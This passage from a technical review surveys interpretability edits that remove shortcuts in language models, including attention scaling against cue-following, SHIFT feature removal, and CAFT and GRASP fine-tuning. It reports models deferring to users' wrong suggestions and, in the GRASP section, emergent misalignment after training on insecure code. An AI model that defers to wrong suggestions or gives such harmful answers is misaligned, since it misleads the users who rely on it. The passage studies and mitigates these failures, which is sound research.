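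The scaling can't treat correct suggestions differently from incorrect ones, because "I think the answer is B" is the same sentence whether B is right or wrong. To tell them apart, a model needs other evidence, such as how much the speaker knows. Gemma uses such evidence poorly. When the user began with "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option, the model still chose that option on 71% of the questions.

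The model's own work on the problem is another source of evidence. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, the rate at which it followed wrong suggestions fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, where it can calculate the answer. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 92% to 64%.

Scaling also requires someone to mark the cue. This is easy in Laya, where the option's name always appears in the same place, but harder when a user's opinion can appear anywhere. Gupta and colleagues found that one of Gemma's heads, L17.H3, can help locate the cue. When they blocked attention to the six tokens that this head attended to most, the model correctly answered 88% of trivia questions that included a wrong opinion. Blocking attention to the exact words of the suggested answer gave 87%. Using another head, chosen without labels for the cue's location, gave 65%.

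An automatic version would also block tokens in prompts that contain no cue. On 108 questions that the model could answer, with no cue present, blocking the six tokens left 84% of the answers correct, and blocking a random span left 87%. Blocking the six tokens therefore lowers accuracy on these questions by about 16 points, which is a large loss if few prompts contain a misleading opinion.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

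An edit can be more precise if it acts on the signals inside an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of a few feature directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero. Setting one $z_i$ to zero removes that feature and leaves the others in place.

Marks and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), used this to remove shortcuts from classifiers. Their method, SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), has four steps:

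1. Find the features that causally contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

They tested it on short biographies, with a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found 67 contributing features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

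The table shows results on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if the classifier ignored gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
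| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT thus did nearly as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled examples in which gender and profession disagreed. The person's judgement also helped. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that most affected how well predictions matched gender, which they could identify only with the balanced data, average accuracy was the same but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%.

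This experiment provides little evidence about damage elsewhere, because the classifier performs only one task. A feature for female-associated words is useless for telling nurses from professors, but a general assistant needs it to continue a sentence about a woman with "her". Removing the same 55 features from an assistant could do considerable harm.

The method is also laborious, because someone has to train the autoencoders and read every feature. Any part of the shortcut that the autoencoders miss stays hidden. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead of a person to judge the features and extended the test to Gemma-2-2B, where removing features again improved a biased classifier. Scores with and without the language model's judgements had a correlation of 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reduced a classifier's reliance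 on gender with autoencoders specialised for a subject area. But it used balanced labels to choose the features, and SHIFT's main advantage is that it doesn't need them.

Researchers later turned SHIFT into spurious correlation removal, a benchmark for autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes the test as training a classifier on data where profession and gender are correlated, zeroing the features most associated with gender, and measuring accuracy on balanced data. A high score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder has isolated gender in separate features, which can be removed without damaging other information.

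*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the score doesn't reliably measure this. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that training made them worse. When it removed ten, the score fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On artificial data with known true features, autoencoders that had recovered those features better tended to score lower when the test removed many features.

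The 2024 erasure study reported the opposite trend, with scores rising during training. It removed 50 features and used different autoencoders in a different layer, so the trend seems to depend on the settings. Chanin recommends against using the benchmark to compare autoencoders. The result on biographies still stands, because the classifier clearly improved, but a good benchmark score is weak evidence that an autoencoder can remove a new cue cleanly.

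### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the model from learning it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its residual-stream activations change.
2. Extract the main directions of change with principal component analysis, or use the features of a sparse autoencoder.
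3. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction most and mark the unwanted ones.
4. Fine-tune the original model while removing the marked directions at chosen layers.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the marked directions, the removal is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h.$$

This is the same operation as removing a probe's direction, but with several directions. Because it is applied during training, gradients can't flow through these directions, and the model has to learn the task without them.

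CAFT has two drawbacks for the present purpose. Someone must recognise the unwanted direction, and the edit removes everything along it, including information that the original model used for good reasons. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, address both with a method called GRASP. It edits the gradients instead of the activations:

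1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA and save the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix.
2. For each $\Delta W$, compute the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$, which describe the strongest single pattern in the change: it reads along $v$ and writes along $u$. Then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but at every step remove this pattern from the gradient $G$:

$$G \leftarrow G - (u^\top G\, v)\, u v^\top.$$

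For example, take a two-by-two matrix with $u = v = (1, 0)$ and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit sets the 3 to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. Training can still change the other three weights, while the first weight keeps its value from before fine-tuning.

No step uses labels, so the method depends on the strongest pattern being the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that an unwanted trait shared by every training example pushes the weights in the same way each time, so these pushes add up. A complex task pushes them in many different ways. Suppose that the shared push has average strength $\alpha$ along the true directions $u_S$ and $v_S$, and that the task's average gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r$ patterns. They prove that

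$$|u^\top u_S| \cdot |v^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert \mu_T \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{r}} - \varepsilon_N,$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. If the shared push is five times as strong as the task's and $r$ is 16, the middle term is 0.1, so with enough data the match is at least 0.9 out of 1.

They tested GRASP on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. An ideal method would preserve the trained behavior of writing insecure code but eliminate the misaligned answers to general questions.

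| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP did best on both measures after three passes. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. With a direction computed from labelled answers in place of GRASP's, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two. The researchers think the model had found other directions for the same trait.

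The other two tests are less clear-cut. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Removing the same direction from the activations during training cut them only to 1.3%, but the resulting model followed the style of the medical training data better than the GRASP model did.

In the third test, they fine-tuned the same small model on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with normal fine-tuning, but only to 0.40 with GRASP. They also report that the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with normal fine-tuning. However, the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP only reduced the harm from this training.

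None of these tests involves a cue in the input, because the unwanted trait was a general tendency of the training data. The proof also assumes that every example has the trait. An actor's name that appears in 0.3% of film reviews violates this assumption and would probably not produce the strongest pattern in the weight change. GRASP would do little about a shortcut the model already has, since it preserves what the original weights do. The heads that carry misleading cues in Llama existed before assistant training, so applying GRASP during that training would leave them in place. Singh's penalty on the overlap between cue and task directions also acts during fine-tuning. It was at least tested on planted cues, though its reported gains are doubtful.

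### Does finding a component show where to edit?

A result on factual knowledge casts doubt on whether locating a shortcut helps in editing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined causal tracing, which adds noise to the input to disrupt a model's memory of a fact, then restores the activations in one layer to see how much of the fact comes back. They edited facts at different layers and tried to predict how well each edit worked. Adding the tracing results to a prediction based only on the edited layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

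Tracing shows where information is present in the normal run, but an edit can also succeed in other layers, wherever changing the weights can produce a different answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in a later layer can override what an earlier layer wrote.

This result casts doubt on an edit only when the search and the repair use different interventions, for example when a developer finds heads by patching and then retrains only those heads. When researchers find heads by resetting them and then reset the same heads on new questions, the success rate on those questions directly measures how well the repair works.

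Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that found the opinion heads, tested this second practice in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a target task while trying to preserve its accuracy on science questions. They compared updating all the weights, updating only 800 weight matrices that a circuit search had identified as important for the target task, and updating only 800 random matrices with the same split between attention and MLPs.

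For arithmetic, updating 800 matrices worked better than updating everything, but updating the identified matrices worked no better than updating random ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer weights. However, no version raised arithmetic accuracy above its level before training, so it was hard to show an advantage in this setting.

Chen and colleagues explain the result by the circuit's movement during training. They measured the causal effect $I$ of every connection $e$ before and after an update and added up the changes:

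$$CD = \sum_{e} \bigl|\,I_e^{\text{before}} - I_e^{\text{after}}\bigr|.$$

Connections that involve attention changed much more than those within MLPs. If training would normally shift a task to other components, freezing those components because they look unimportant beforehand prevents the shift. Chen and colleagues found support for this when they let a model train freely, searched for its circuit afterwards, and then retrained the original model, updating only the components in that circuit. Accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions was substantially better than with the circuit found before training.

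They argue that locating components seems to work in other studies because those studies mostly edit factual knowledge, which depends on the more stable MLPs. Their evidence for this is thin. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, it forgot 73.6% with the identified matrices and 71.6% with random ones. For a copying skill that depends on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

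Most of the shortcuts located so far depend on attention heads, so their locations might go out of date quickly. But in Gemma and Llama, the cue-following heads still carried most of the remaining errors after consistency training. The two findings are compatible because $CD$ sums changes over all connections, so it can be large even if the few most important heads stay the same. How far a shortcut moves probably depends on the training, so developers who plan to edit a model should repeat the search after each round of training. GRASP avoids part of this problem by extracting its direction from a completed fine-tuning run.

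### Errors that a probe can detect but steering cannot correct

Even an up-to-date direction may be useless for editing. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Liu calls such an error overthinking if at least six of ten attempts at the same question were correct. (Halawi and colleagues use the word differently.)

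A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, a statistically reliable but modest improvement over the 66.7% expected from always guessing the more common type. Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding directions to the residual stream, testing 29 combinations of direction, layers and strength on up to 1,273 questions.

| Edit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction for the type of error detected | −0.2 points |
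| Adding the direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 points |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 points |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 points |
| Small non-linear network trained to correct activations | +2.8 points |

None of the targeted configurations reliably helped. The steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions where Liu compared them, but it spoiled at least as many as it corrected. Removing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177.

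Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps with what the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of each error direction was common to all types of error. The same code successfully steered refusals, whose direction was almost entirely separate from the error directions. Liu suggests checking this overlap before trying to steer, but one success and one failure aren't enough to show how much overlap is too much. The non-linear network corrected 140 answers but damaged 104. This small gain suggests that the useful and harmful parts can be partly separated, though not by adding a fixed vector.

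These errors are probably harder to correct than shortcuts. The probe reads the activations after the model has written its reasoning. At the end of the question, before any reasoning, it did little better than chance (54.4%), so the error develops while the model is writing. A misleading cue is already in the prompt, where an edit can act on it before the model answers. Liu's result therefore doesn't show that steering must fail for cues. Subtracting a cue's own direction reversed some flips in Llama, though far fewer than resetting eight heads did.

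Steering can also change its intended target without correcting the error. Gupta and colleagues tested the common idea that models follow cues because they are unsure. They steered models along a direction for confidence, which they measured as the correct option's lead when there was no cue. In Gemma-2-9B, this changed confidence by up to 41 percentage points but cue-following by at most 3. Across 13 settings in four model families, higher confidence went with less cue-following in seven and more in six.

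### What the edits cost

How much damage an edit does depends largely on whether the model can get the useful information another way. Blocking the option names in Laya does almost no damage because the descriptions contain the same information. But the model often can't reach the right answer without a user's correct suggestion, so every edit that weakens correct and wrong suggestions alike also loses some correct answers.

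The edits in the table apply to different models and shortcuts, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. "Transfer" means researchers tested the edit on a dataset, position or cue they hadn't used to design it.

| Intervention | Effect on the shortcut | Cost elsewhere | Transfer tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating five heads that copy false labels (GPT-J) | Closes 39% of the accuracy gap | 1.3 points with correct labels | Yes, on 14 other datasets |
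| Ablating the strongest cue-following head (OLMo-2-7B) | Cue-following falls from 58% to 48% | 17 points on questions without a cue | No |
| Blocking links from markers to names (Laya) | Name-following falls from 67% to 16% | Almost none with the original names | Yes, on other rearrangements and question types |
| Scaling attention to a tenth (Gupta and colleagues) | Removes 75% of the added errors in Gemma | Removes 76% of the help from correct cues | No, and someone must mark each cue |
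| Removing 55 features (Marks and colleagues) | Match with gender falls from 87% to 54% | None on professions; other abilities untested | No |
| Blocking a pattern in the gradient (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | Misaligned answers fall from 4.0% to 0.0% | 1.6 points on the training task | No, each task gets its own pattern |
| Consistency training with ACT (Llama-3.1-8B) | Flips from the trained cue fall from 56% to 24% | Following of correct cues falls from 66% to 18% | Yes, flips from five other cues fall from 42% to 33% |
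| Retraining with randomised names (Laya) | Name-following falls from 59% to 11% | Almost none with the original names | Yes, on new question types it falls from 68% to 27% |
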